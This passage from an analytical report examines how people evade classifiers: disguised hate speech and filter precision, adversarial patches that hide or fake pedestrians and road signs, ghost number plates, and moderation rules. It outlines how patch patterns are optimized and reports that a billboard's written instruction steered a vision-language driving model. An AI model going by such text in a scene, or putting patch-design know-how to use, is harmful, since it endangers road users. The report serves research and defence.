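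A rule that flags every disguised word selects 2,114 posts, of which 120 (5.7%) are hateful. It flags almost 17 innocent posts for each hateful one and still misses 180 hateful posts. Disguise raises the probability that a post is hateful from 0.3% to 5.7% here, which is some evidence of hate but not enough to remove the post.

In general, if *h* is the share of posts that are hateful, *a* the share of hateful posts with a disguised word, and *b* the share of other posts with one, the proportion of flags that are correct is

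*ah* / (*ah* + *b*(1 − *h*)).

Half the flags are correct only when *a*/*b* equals (1 − *h*)/*h*. In this example, hateful writers would have to disguise words about 332 times as often as everyone else, instead of 20 times. If innocent posts contained altered words as often as the videos in Zhao's sample (15%), fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

If the same rule were used on an extremist forum where 30% of posts were hateful, and the other two rates stayed the same, about 90% of its flags would be correct. A moderator who has seen it succeed there could easily expect too much of it on a general platform.

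The rule would probably also get worse with use. Innocent writers who lose posts look for new disguises, as the TikTok creators did when they thought the software had learned to detect "seggs", an altered spelling of "sex". Each new disguise adds to the harmless material that the rule flags. Strategic classification predicts this burden on deserving people, and here the added harmless material also makes the platform's evidence less reliable.

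### What missed hate costs

People who favour stricter filters reply that lenient filters also silence people. Someone who meets abuse in a conversation may leave it, and nobody counts the posts they would have written. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) cites research showing that targets of contempt tend to withdraw from social groups. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) cites findings that when online political conversations turn toxic, many people keep quiet to avoid harassment or conflict.

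This is good evidence that abuse drives people away, but a stricter filter helps only if hiding the abuse brings them back. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) tested this on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, in two randomized trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments after someone reported them, which reduced views of such comments by only 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments with the Perspective API as soon as they appeared and hid those that scored 0.70 or more, which reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

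Neither trial found a significant effect on how often people visited or how much they read or posted, even when the filter was almost complete. People also wrote as many offensive posts as before. The samples were large enough to detect very small effects.

The trials' results may not hold for hate speech. Nextdoor users join under their real names and addresses, and the filters covered rude comments that mostly stayed within the rules. Before the first trial, the average user saw only about two reported comments a month, so the filters had little to protect them from. Averaging over 100,000 people could also obscure a large benefit to the few who are attacked.

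Stronger measures seem to be more effective. Grüning and Katsaros cite research finding that after Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, the members who stayed on the site used less hate speech. They also cite a study of Facebook comments in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely in future, while quietly hiding it had no significant effect. Authors can learn from a removal they know about, but when the removal is wrong, they also learn to disguise the word next time.

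The two kinds of harm often fall on the same people. A gay viewer on Twitch may read abuse that AutoMod missed and then find that AutoMod has blocked a supportive reply. A stricter setting may make that viewer safer, but it can limit their own freedom as well as other people's.

A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag also does harm, because it jolts its passengers and may cause the driver behind to hit it. But carmakers can err on the side of braking without harming whatever the car mistook for a pedestrian, and if the doubtful shape turns out to be a person, that person gets to cross. When a platform errs on the side of removal, the person it misjudges loses the chance to speak.

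## How adversarial patches hide or fake objects

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make an object detector fail. In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss a real object, such as a person or a stop sign. In an appearing attack, it makes the detector report an object that is not there.

### The first patches

Researchers have known since about 2013 that slight changes to an image's pixels, often too faint for people to notice, can make a classifier choose the wrong label. Changes that faint rarely survive printing and photography. A patch confines the change to one small area, where it can be as strong as the designer likes. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit two early methods, a patch that Google researchers published in 2017 and LaVAN from 2018, with showing that altering a small region is enough and that the attack can work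 on physical objects.

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on traffic signs. Their method could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a pattern on cardboard that hid the person holding it from a person detector.

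Most of these patterns are garish, so later researchers have tried to disguise them as graffiti, shadows or rust. Ji and colleagues confine theirs to the edge of a sign because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle.

### How a designer computes a pattern

A detector first proposes many rectangular regions, called boxes, that might contain an object. It gives each box an objectness score, for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a class score, for how likely that object is to be, for example, a person. It multiplies these scores to get the box's confidence. The detector drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold, often around 0.5, and then removes duplicates that overlap heavily.

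Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.9. Its confidence is their product, 0.81, so the detector reports a person. If a pattern on the pedestrian's chest lowers the objectness to 0.5, the confidence falls to 0.45, which is below the detector's threshold, and the detector discards the box. The pedestrian goes undetected only if every other box around them also falls below the threshold.

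To find such a pattern, a designer pastes a trial version onto people in a collection of photographs and runs the detector. Since the detector is a mathematical function, the designer can use calculus to work out how to change each pixel of the pattern to lower the score. The designer changes all the pixels slightly and repeats the process many times. Engineers train neural networks in the same way, except that they adjust the network instead of the pictures.

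A pattern that works in one photograph may fail as soon as the wearer turns or a cloud passes. The designer therefore looks for the pattern *p* that does best on average, by minimizing

E[max *sᵢ*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*))] + *a* × *N*(*p*) + *b* × *V*(*p*).

- *x* is a photograph from the collection, and *t* is a random choice of viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) is the photograph with the pattern pasted in under those conditions.
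- *sᵢ* is the confidence of box *i* as a person. The formula takes the highest one, because a single surviving box is enough for a detection.
- E is the average over photographs and conditions. Researchers call this step expectation over transformation.
- *N*(*p*) is the non-printability score, which is high when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
- *V*(*p*) is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low produces smooth blotches, which survive printing and camera blur better than fine speckle.
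- *a* and *b* set how much the designer cares about printability and smoothness compared with fooling the detector.

For an appearing attack, the designer pastes the pattern into scenes without a stop sign and raises the "stop sign" score instead.

Published patches differ in which detector scores they lower. Thys and colleagues tried three scores and found that lowering the highest objectness worked best. According to Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, most later designers did the same. Cao and colleagues instead multiply the objectness, the person score and the overlap between the box and the person's true position, so that their patch attacks the boxes that locate the person best.

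In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared the parts of the formula and found that averaging over viewing geometry widened the range of positions from which a patch worked, while the printability and smoothness terms mainly affected how the pattern looked and printed.

### Using a pattern on another model

The calculation requires access to the detector's internals, which carmakers do not publish. An attacker can instead compute a pattern on a freely available model and try it on the real target, a method called transfer. This sometimes works, presumably because detectors trained on similar pictures rely on similar features, but Ji and colleagues note that no explanation of why adversarial patterns work at all is widely accepted.

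Researchers usually measure how well a patch transfers by how far it lowers average precision, which summarizes a detector's precision and recall over all thresholds. Cao and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the danger. A patch may break one good box around a person into several poor ones, or shrink it to the person's upper body. The person then counts as missed because no box overlaps them by at least half, but a car would still brake for the upper half of a pedestrian. Cao and colleagues count a photograph as a successful attack only if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

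They used that stricter measure to test a patch they computed on YOLO v2, an old but widely studied detector. The table compares its results with those of a random-noise patch, averaged over eight sets of photographs.

| Detector | Someone vanishes with random noise | Someone vanishes with the computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used to compute the patch) | 16% | 71% |
| YOLO v3 | 17% | 50% |
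| YOLO v4 | 18% | 31% |
| YOLO v5 | 22% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 47% |
| SSD | 18% | 50% |

The random noise serves as a control. It covers part of each person and is enough to make a detector miss somebody in about a fifth of the photographs, probably because many contain small figures in the distance. On detectors that the designers had not used, the computed pattern raised that share by 13 to 33 percentage points. The pattern therefore still works on other detectors, but it loses much of its original effect.

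One remedy is to compute the pattern on several models at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on a third model, SSD (*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*). On a standard set of photographs, SSD's average precision was 57% with a plain grey patch and 32% with the computed one.

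Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack pedestrian detectors in a companion study from the same university, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They reason that a later stage of a detector can make up for damage to an earlier one. If a patch lowers the confidence of one box, a neighbouring box may still locate the person. Their objective therefore has separate terms for lowering the confidence, moving the boxes off the person and disrupting the removal of duplicate boxes.

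Yan and colleagues set the average precision on unpatched photographs at 100%. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, their patches cut it to between 1% and 28% against the model used to design them, and to below 45% for every pairing of eight detectors. These figures use the measure that Cao and colleagues criticize. The study also has no grey or random patch for comparison, so some of the drop may come from simply covering part of the body.

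### Printed patches in front of a camera

Cao and colleagues also printed their patch on an A4 sheet and fixed it to the chest of a volunteer, who stood facing a car as it approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car filmed the test. With a blank sheet, a small, fast detector called YOLO v4-tiny detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, the detector missed the person for a continuous 2.30 seconds, from under four metres away until the car reached the volunteer. With three older patches, it missed the person for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds.

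The result is striking for a sheet of office paper, but the set-up favoured the patch. The person didn't move or turn, and the detector was a light one running on phone video, without a real car's other sensors or tracking software. The car took about ten seconds to cover the 20 metres, so if 2.30 seconds was the longest gap between detections in the whole approach, the detector must have found the person at least occasionally before the last four metres. A car at that speed can stop in under a metre once it brakes.

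Yan and colleagues tested a patch 24 centimetres wide, with 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success, especially when the person faced the camera. But the greatest distance was 1.5 metres, which suits a camera beside a door. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers that distance in less than a fifth of a second. Zhu and colleagues present their physical tests only as pictures and give no success rate.

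Yuan and Zhang measured more systematically where a printed patch stops working. They attached patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 300 times from different positions. They counted an attack as successful if an image classifier gave the object the specific wrong label that the patch's designers had chosen. Attacks succeeded in 45% of the photographs overall, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

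| Distance from the object | Up to 15° from the front | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | no figure |

The 67% is odd, since a patch should work less well when seen from the side. With only seven objects, one or two easy ones may explain it. The drop beyond three metres matters more for traffic, because a car has to recognize a sign from much farther away.

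Yuan and Zhang also tested a common shortcut, in which researchers distort a flat picture of the patch and paste it into a photograph. For close views from the side, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 60%, but the printed patches succeeded in 0.2% of cases. Studies that rely on pasting can therefore greatly overestimate the danger.

### Four commercial cars

Researchers outside the car industry can rarely experiment directly on a production car's detector, but they can rent the car and test it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested hiding attacks on the sign recognition of four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The paper keeps individual results anonymous by naming five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, without saying which four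 were tested.

Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already transferred between models on physical objects. None of the original teams had released its code, so the group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the later results.

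The researchers computed each attack on two freely available detectors, which gave six patches for each type of sign. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs; one car could do both. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations of patch and recognition function in three drives on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h). They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

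| Car | Sign | Patches that hid the sign, out of six | Car keeps a sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. But car 2 missed the stop sign every time with either of two patches. One of these used the 2018 sticker method, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, hid nothing from any of the cars, although its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial car with it.

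A published transfer rate is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable a particular car is, so the low average doesn't show that a given manufacturer's car is safe. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the maker of car 2.

Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because a patch that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count all sales of the five brands, which assumes that every model of a brand uses the same software.

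### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the cars kept displaying signs that were no longer in view. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars acted as if the sign were still there until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

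This design makes sense for signs, which do not move. It also means that a hiding attack has to work at every moment at which the car could store the sign. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an attack works at moment *i*. If the moments are independent, the probability that a hiding attack succeeds over the whole approach is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*.

An appearing attack has to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign. It fails only if it fails at every moment, so its probability of success is

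1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

If an approach consists of 20 independent moments, a patch that hides a sign with a probability of 0.9 at each moment keeps it hidden throughout 12% of approaches. A poster that produces a false sign with a probability of 0.1 at each moment does so at least once in 88% of approaches.

An attack with a good average success rate can therefore still fail on most approaches to a sign. Wang and colleagues tested the 2018 stickers on the detector they were designed for. The stickers hid a stop sign in all frames taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average over all distances was 57%, but with memory included, the estimated success rate for a whole approach was 6.6%. For another method that can both hide and fake signs, the estimates on unfamiliar detectors were 12% for hiding and 64% for faking.

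The number of moments at which a patch must work depends on the car's speed. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it. At 5 mph it has about 13 chances, so a patch that works with a probability of 0.9 each time would succeed on about 25% of approaches. At 35 mph the car has about two chances, and the same patch would succeed on 81%. Driving slowly in a car park was safer but made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road, so 6.67% may be too low for ordinary traffic.

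Real moments are not independent either, because a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, when the distance and light have hardly changed. In the extreme case, where the patch works either throughout an approach or not at all, a probability of 0.9 stays 0.9 for hiding and 0.1 stays 0.1 for faking. The formulas are best read as showing whether memory raises or lowers each attack's chance of success. The true probabilities lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

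Memory also can't fully explain the car park results, because the only car on which any patch worked was Car 2, which had memory, and Car 1 had none. The commercial detectors probably also differ from the academic ones in ways that outsiders cannot examine.

This kind of memory doesn't work for pedestrians either, because they walk away from the place where the car last detected them. Short-term tracking may still help. Trackers can keep an object for three seconds, so a car with one might have bridged the 2.30-second gap in the A4 test.

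### Posters that a car takes for signs

If memory favours appearing attacks, they should work well against commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two production cars. The team, which includes two researchers from the car park study, used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that detectors label as road signs.

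The researchers drove each car past a poster ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between passes by driving away from the site. On 97% of the passes, the display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning for children crossing. They recorded only what the display showed, so the test does not show whether a car would have braked. In a simulator, a poster of the same kind made a driving system stop in all ten runs. Older posters never did, because the detector reacted to them only at close range, too late to affect the driving.

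The gap between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with the expected effect of memory, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The two studies used different patterns, and the newer method also transferred far better than older posters in single-image tests, where memory plays no part.

### Signs that work by being read

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in words. Written text in a scene can mislead these models. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), legible signs steered one such driving model in up to 82% of simulated cases. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model instructed to drive ahead followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, and in another scene it drove on despite a real "Road Closed" sign. Vision-language models outside driving have the same weakness. *Not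 What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading words in the picture lowered the accuracy of 99 such models by an average of 26%. Engineers cannot just make a car ignore text, because it has to obey real signs. The model needs to distinguish writing meant for traffic from other writing, as human drivers easily do.

### Why the definition stays intact

Patches differ from most things that confuse a car's detector because an adversary designs them and can compute a new one after the detector is repaired. Most other sources of confusion, such as fog or half-hidden figures, involve no adversary.

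An adversarial patch exploits a classifier's errors rather than a gap in the category's definition. The same is true of the camouflage clothing in *AdvTiles* and of a few stickers on a stop sign.

Ma and colleagues came close to testing this. They asked 121 people whether various pictures contained a real sign. About 90% said yes for genuine signs, but only 21% did for the new posters. Most people therefore agreed with the written definition rather than the detector.

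The survey also shows where that agreement ends. An older type of poster contained the readable word "STOP", and 68% of people took it for a real stop sign. Whether a convincing forgery counts as a stop sign depends on how the specification defines one, so a better detector cannot settle it. A sticker that covers the number on a speed limit sign causes a similar problem, because human drivers can't read the sign either. Patches avoid this problem of definition only when people can still tell what the object is.

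Within that limit, engineers have a well-defined repair. They can photograph people wearing patches, label them "pedestrian" and retrain the detector. Retraining may still not work. Cao and colleagues tried another defence, which looks for patches and blacks them out. On one set of driving photographs, the share in which the detector missed somebody rose from 38% to 51% with this defence. It often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it sometimes mistook buildings behind the pedestrians for patches.

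## When road users do change how they look to cameras

The people who wore printed patches in front of cars were volunteers in experiments. Ordinary pedestrians and cyclists benefit from being seen, and many buy lights, bright jackets and reflective strips. The claim that they rarely disguise themselves from cars is an inference from that motive, not from a count of what people wear.

Drivers have a reason to hide their number plates from enforcement cameras. The camera photographs a car, software reads the plate, and an agency sends the owner a fine or a toll bill. If the software cannot read the plate, the agency does not know whom to bill.

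### Unreadable plates in New York

More than 5% of the vehicles that pass New York's speed cameras, red-light cameras and toll stations each month go unidentified, according to the Manhattan Borough President's *Ghost Car Governance*, an undated policy plan. The city transport department's cameras alone take over 100,000 unreadable pictures a month.

Streetsblog's *Data* shows the trend most clearly. It uses the department's own figures, up to the end of 2022, on the share of plates triggering an enforcement camera that were unreadable.

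| Month | Unreadable plates |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | 1.26% |
| August 2021 | 4.72% |
| December 2021 | 3.98% |
| August 2022 | 7.38% |
| December 2022 | 4.66% |

The share started rising in 2020, when the city began adding speed cameras. It peaked in August 2022, when the cameras went from running during the day on weekdays to running around the clock. This timing suggests that drivers hid their plates because there were more cameras.

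But the pandemic also began in 2020. Many states closed their motor vehicle offices, and fraudulent temporary tags, the plates a car carries until its permanent ones arrive, became much more common. The department has trouble linking these tags to an owner, so they count as unreadable, as do cars with no plate. So the total includes many cars whose owners did nothing to fool the software.

The peak is also hard to explain by camera hours alone, because the share had dropped to 4.66% by December. August was higher than December in both years, so comparing the same month across years is fairer. The share rose by more than half between the two Augusts, but by only about a sixth between the two Decembers.

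The share of cars with unreadable plates can rise without anyone altering a plate. The department reported a 25% decline in speeding after the cameras began running all day. Suppose 100,000 cars trigger the cameras and 5,000 of them have unreadable plates. If a quarter of the drivers with readable plates stop speeding and the others don't change, the unreadable share rises from 5% to 6.6%, though the number of unreadable cars is still 5,000.

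The agency that runs tolls on several of the city's bridges put unreadable plates at a much lower 0.9% in 2022, counting only fraudulent or obstructed ones. Its equipment reads a plate only if it finds no electronic payment tag. Streetsblog notes that many drivers pay these tolls but obscure their plates to avoid the city's cameras. The agency's figure would miss most of these drivers, who want to avoid speeding fines, and Streetsblog does not count them.

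### Where "one in 15" comes from

In December 2025 the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, a cross-party group in the British Parliament, reported that as many as one vehicle in 15 may carry modified plates that break the rules. These include "ghost" plates, which look normal to people but defeat automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), the camera network that police and councils use. The motoring organization RAC announced the findings in *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*.

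The group did not measure the 1 in 15 figure itself. The plate dealer Regtransfers, in *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, quotes a sentence in the report that begins "Recent reports suggest around 1 in 15". Lancefield (2025) attributed the estimate to "researchers" in the Independent article *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'*. Six months earlier, Lepone (2025) had described the same figure as new research from a report by the Chartered Trading Standards Institute in *'Ghost number plates' could result in vehicle seizure, warns CTSI*.

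The figure was already circulating in October 2023. In his *Letter to the Secretary of State for Transport* (2023), Fraser Sampson, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, mentioned "one recent estimate" of one driver in 15 but did not name its source.

The figure probably comes from a police investigation that Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner, wrote up. The investigation found "ANPR-defeating material" on 6% of cars, according to Highways News' *"Two million" doctoring number plates to avoid ULEZ*, which relies on a Daily Telegraph story. The cars were all on one section of dual carriageway near Gatwick airport, according to Auto Express' *New tech to crack down on drivers using 'stealth plates'*. The link is uncertain because 6% is closer to one in 17, and Auto Express treats the two figures as separate estimates.

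If the link is right, the national figure comes from a single road near an airport, where traffic may well include more taxis than usual. The category also changed as people repeated the number. Porter's figure was for cars with material that defeats cameras, while the parliamentary group's report refers to plates that cameras may be unable to read, and the RAC's announcement refers to plates that break the rules. Cameras can still read some plates that break the rules, and dirt can make a plate unreadable without anyone having modified it. Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2025) records a transport minister telling Parliament in April 2025 that work to quantify illegal plates was still going on.

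The Motor Insurers' Bureau (which deals with the cost of uninsured drivers), the RAC and the plate manufacturers' association funded the inquiry. The manufacturers could gain from the report's proposal to cut the number of small sellers. That is another reason to want a proper count, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

More direct evidence comes from London, where the police and Transport for London carried out 1,000 vehicle checks in March 2023 with cameras that can detect ghost plates. They found non-compliant plates on 41% of the taxis and private hire vehicles. Later checks of about 800 vehicles found 38%, and the RAC takes the drop as a sign that enforcement was working. The drop is weak evidence of that, because if both were random samples of those sizes, a difference of at least three points would arise by chance about one time in five.

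The high level is more informative. A taxi driver may pass charging cameras all day, and the parliamentary group heard that many drivers tamper with their plates to avoid road and drop-off charges. A rate six times the national estimate is consistent with this motive, although checks where officers expected to find offenders would exaggerate the difference.

### When hiding a plate pays

The penalty for breaking the plate rules is £100. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker suggested that this made a false plate a better option than insuring the car (Hansard, *Number Plates Intended to Defeat Enforcement Cameras*, 2026).

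The incentive model from strategic classification makes the same point. Ignoring the price of the plate, hiding it pays if

*B* > *q* × *F*,

where *B* is what the driver avoids paying in a month, *q* is the chance of being caught in that month, and *F* is the penalty. Suppose a taxi driver would avoid £60 a month and an occasional visitor £5. With a £100 penalty, the taxi driver gains unless the chance of being caught is above 60%, while the visitor gains only if it is below 5%. At £1,000, the maximum fine, these limits fall to 6% and 0.5%.

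Sampson's letter applies this reasoning to emission zones, where drivers of older, dirtier vehicles pay a daily charge. He thought the incentive to game ANPR had arguably never been greater, and expected more evasion as more charging schemes relied on it. A new charge can make evasion worthwhile even if the cameras don't change.

### Better cameras and wider laws

British police are testing cameras designed to recognize ghost plates. In a two-week trial in Birmingham, one system made 4,335 detections involving 2,961 vehicles, according to Road Safety GB's *Operation Phantom exposes thousands of illegal 'ghost plates' in Birmingham* (2025). Highways News' *West Midlands Police trial AI camera in ghost plate crackdown* adds that ordinary ANPR would probably have missed these vehicles.

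A camera from another company, MAV Systems, compares infrared and colour pictures of each plate. Richman (2026), in *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law*, reports that police trials have detected between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day in some busy areas. Some of the trials had lasted nearly two years by September 2026. Without a check for false alarms, these counts cannot show that the system works, though Richman takes them as a sign that it does. A camera that wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 passing cars a day would report 500 ghost plates a day even if there were none.

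The government is also paying for a national roads policing centre, which will test goggles that let officers spot plates cameras cannot read, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*. Wolverhampton's council, the first to install its own detection cameras, warned taxi drivers that they could lose their licences, which is a far bigger deterrent than a £100 fine for someone who drives for a living.

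Drivers also adapt to inspections. Cars in Britain must pass a regular roadworthiness test that includes the plates. One speaker in the Lords debate understood that many people with false plates fit a legal set for the test and change back afterwards. The authorities therefore learn little from a test on a known date about which plates a car carries for the rest of the year.

Florida has extended its licence plate offence to cover devices that interfere with a camera's ability to detect or record the plate. Offenders can go to jail. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* describes a sticker that the musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated. People can still read the plate, but plate-reading software often fails to record it. A law that required only that people could read the plate would not cover this sticker. Louis Rossmann, who campaigns for the right to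 repair, objects that Florida's law makes criminals of people who challenge surveillance, even if anyone can identify their car and they have committed no other crime.

### Changing behaviour instead of appearance

Hiding a license plate from a speed camera is an adversarial adaptation because it lets the driver keep speeding. Slowing down is also a response to the camera, but it is what the camera is meant to achieve.

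Pedestrians can also change how they behave around driverless cars. If people learn that these cars always yield, some may step out in front of one when they would have waited for a human driver. This tactic relies on the car recognising them as pedestrians, so a better detector makes it safer for them. Because the classifier has made no error and the definition of a pedestrian has no gap, any remedy has to come from how the car drives or from the traffic rules.

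People who want to stop a driverless car as a prank or a protest have a reason to make it react to more than it should. If they put a traffic cone in its way, the car can label the cone correctly and still be stuck. A shirt printed with a stop sign is closer to an appearing attack. Like a forged sign, it may or may not count as a stop sign under the specification.

A dummy in the passenger seat could serve a similar purpose in a carpool lane, which is reserved for cars carrying at least two people. The driver gains if a camera reports a person who doesn't exist, whereas a pedestrian on a crossing benefits from being correctly labeled as a person. What people gain or lose from a label therefore predicts whether they adapt better than the type of camera does, though the camera still affects which disguises work.

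### Why the law can fix a plate but not a sentence

Number plates exist to be read. The state assigns the registration and sets the plate's format, and a driver who complies gives up only some choice of style. The law can therefore prohibit departures from the standard format regardless of the driver's reason.

Neither the British number plate standard nor the regulations based on it explicitly ruled out plates with raised characters, sold as "3D" and "4D" plates. When suppliers asked about these plates, the licensing agency said they were legal if they met the rest of the standard. Its chief executive later told the parliamentary inquiry that the problem had "gotten out of hand", and that sellers now offered 5D, 6D and 7D versions. The committee responsible for the standard has proposed requiring every finished plate to be flat (UK Parliament, *Vehicle Number Plates*, 2026), which an inspector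 can check by touch.

A platform cannot prescribe a standard format for sentences. If it copied Florida and banned any wording its software could not read, it would remove "unalive" from posts about grief. Hateful writers could switch to ordinary words such as "Googles", which the software reads but misclassifies.

Plates have a similar weakness. A cloned plate carries the registration of someone else's car, so the fine goes to an innocent owner. The plate can meet every format rule and the camera can read it perfectly, so an investigator has to check whether it belongs on that car, much as a moderator has to check what "Googles" means in a particular post. Regtransfers cites BBC figures from London's councils, which recorded 22,450 cases of cloning in 2021 and 36,794 in 2023.

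## How to write a rule for a boundary under attack

A platform can't standardize sentences the way a state standardizes number plates, so its rules have to keep working after people change their wording. Platforms mostly combine three kinds of rule: a list of expressions, a definition by meaning or effect, and a test that requires one signal in the post and another in its context.

### A list of expressions

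Meta keeps a separate slur list for each "market", meaning a region or community, because a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another with the same language. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), before a word goes on a list, regional staff study how people use it and collect at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then check this evidence against Meta's definition of a slur. Meta audits the lists every year.

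People evade a list by using a word that is not on it. Requiring evidence before adding a word protects harmless words, but it also gives people more time to use new coded terms. If staff can find only five uses a week, they need ten weeks to collect 50.

People decide which words go on a moderation word list. Software applies the list consistently, so when they get a word wrong, it repeats their mistake in every post that contains the word. Such a mistake led to *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, a December 2025 ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

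During Kenya's 2022 elections, "tugeges" spread as an insult for voters from the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. Meta put it on a slur list in January 2024. By then Kenyans were also using the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty. In early 2025 a user commented that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges". Meta's software removed the comment and gave the user a strike, and a human moderator upheld the removal. Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment five months after it was posted, and only because the Oversight Board had asked about the word.

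The software and the moderator had both applied the list correctly. Meta had listed the word more than a year after the elections that made it popular, and kept it on the list after its meaning had broadened. In a Turkish case, the Board found that Meta had treated a term as a slur even though people had long used it as political criticism.

Lists also catch people who quote a slur, reclaim it or use it in another sense. Meta's reviewers can allow these uses, but under the 2022 procedure they lean towards removal when they lack context.

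### A definition by meaning or effect

A word list defines hate speech by the words used. Barnes quotes the legal scholar Robert Post on three other ways it could be defined: by the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, or its relation to human dignity. All three require someone to interpret the message.

Several platforms have written their rules to cover disguised speech. YouTube prohibits content whose purpose is to incite hatred and treats implied calls for violence as real threats. Twitch (2020) extended its hate rule to combinations of emotes, the small pictures people post in its chat, even without accompanying text. A general clause in Meta's *Community Standards* allows the company to remove "ambiguous or implicit language" if context makes the violation reasonably clear.

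A post that uses a new code still falls under a definition like these, but the people and software that apply the definition can miss it. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people, one about Brazilian footballers and one under an Irish video against racism. Meta's public rule already prohibited comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance listed the monkey emoji as an example of a possible violation.

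Meta's software nevertheless classified the Brazilian post as harmless and could not identify the Irish comment as English with confidence. Twelve people reported the first and 62 the second, but human reviewers left both up on appeal. Meta removed them only after the Board chose the cases. The definition clearly covered both posts, so these were classifier errors. The Board therefore left the rule unchanged and recommended that Meta regularly audit the training data and add new hateful uses of emojis.

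Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025 the company has also relied mainly on user reports for removals under this policy, except in some countries in crisis. A coded post is therefore least likely to be removed when its readers like the message or don't understand it, since neither group will report it.

Human reviewers often disagree about meaning. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon decision* describes a post that compared ethnic Serbs to rats without naming them. Meta told 397 users who had reported the post that it broke no rule. Later, while explaining that decision to the Board, Meta concluded that the post violated the letter of the policy.

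Legal training does not remove this difficulty. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), legal experts judged whether posts were hate speech that a court could punish. The researchers considered the experts' average agreement slight at best under Greek law (a score of 0.19) and moderate under Italian (0.42) and British law (0.43). In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), ten Arab annotators judged each Arabic post by Facebook's standards, and on 15% of the posts, four to six of them voted for removal. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two annotators agreed on all the safe posts from Bluesky, and that most of their disagreements on other posts concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

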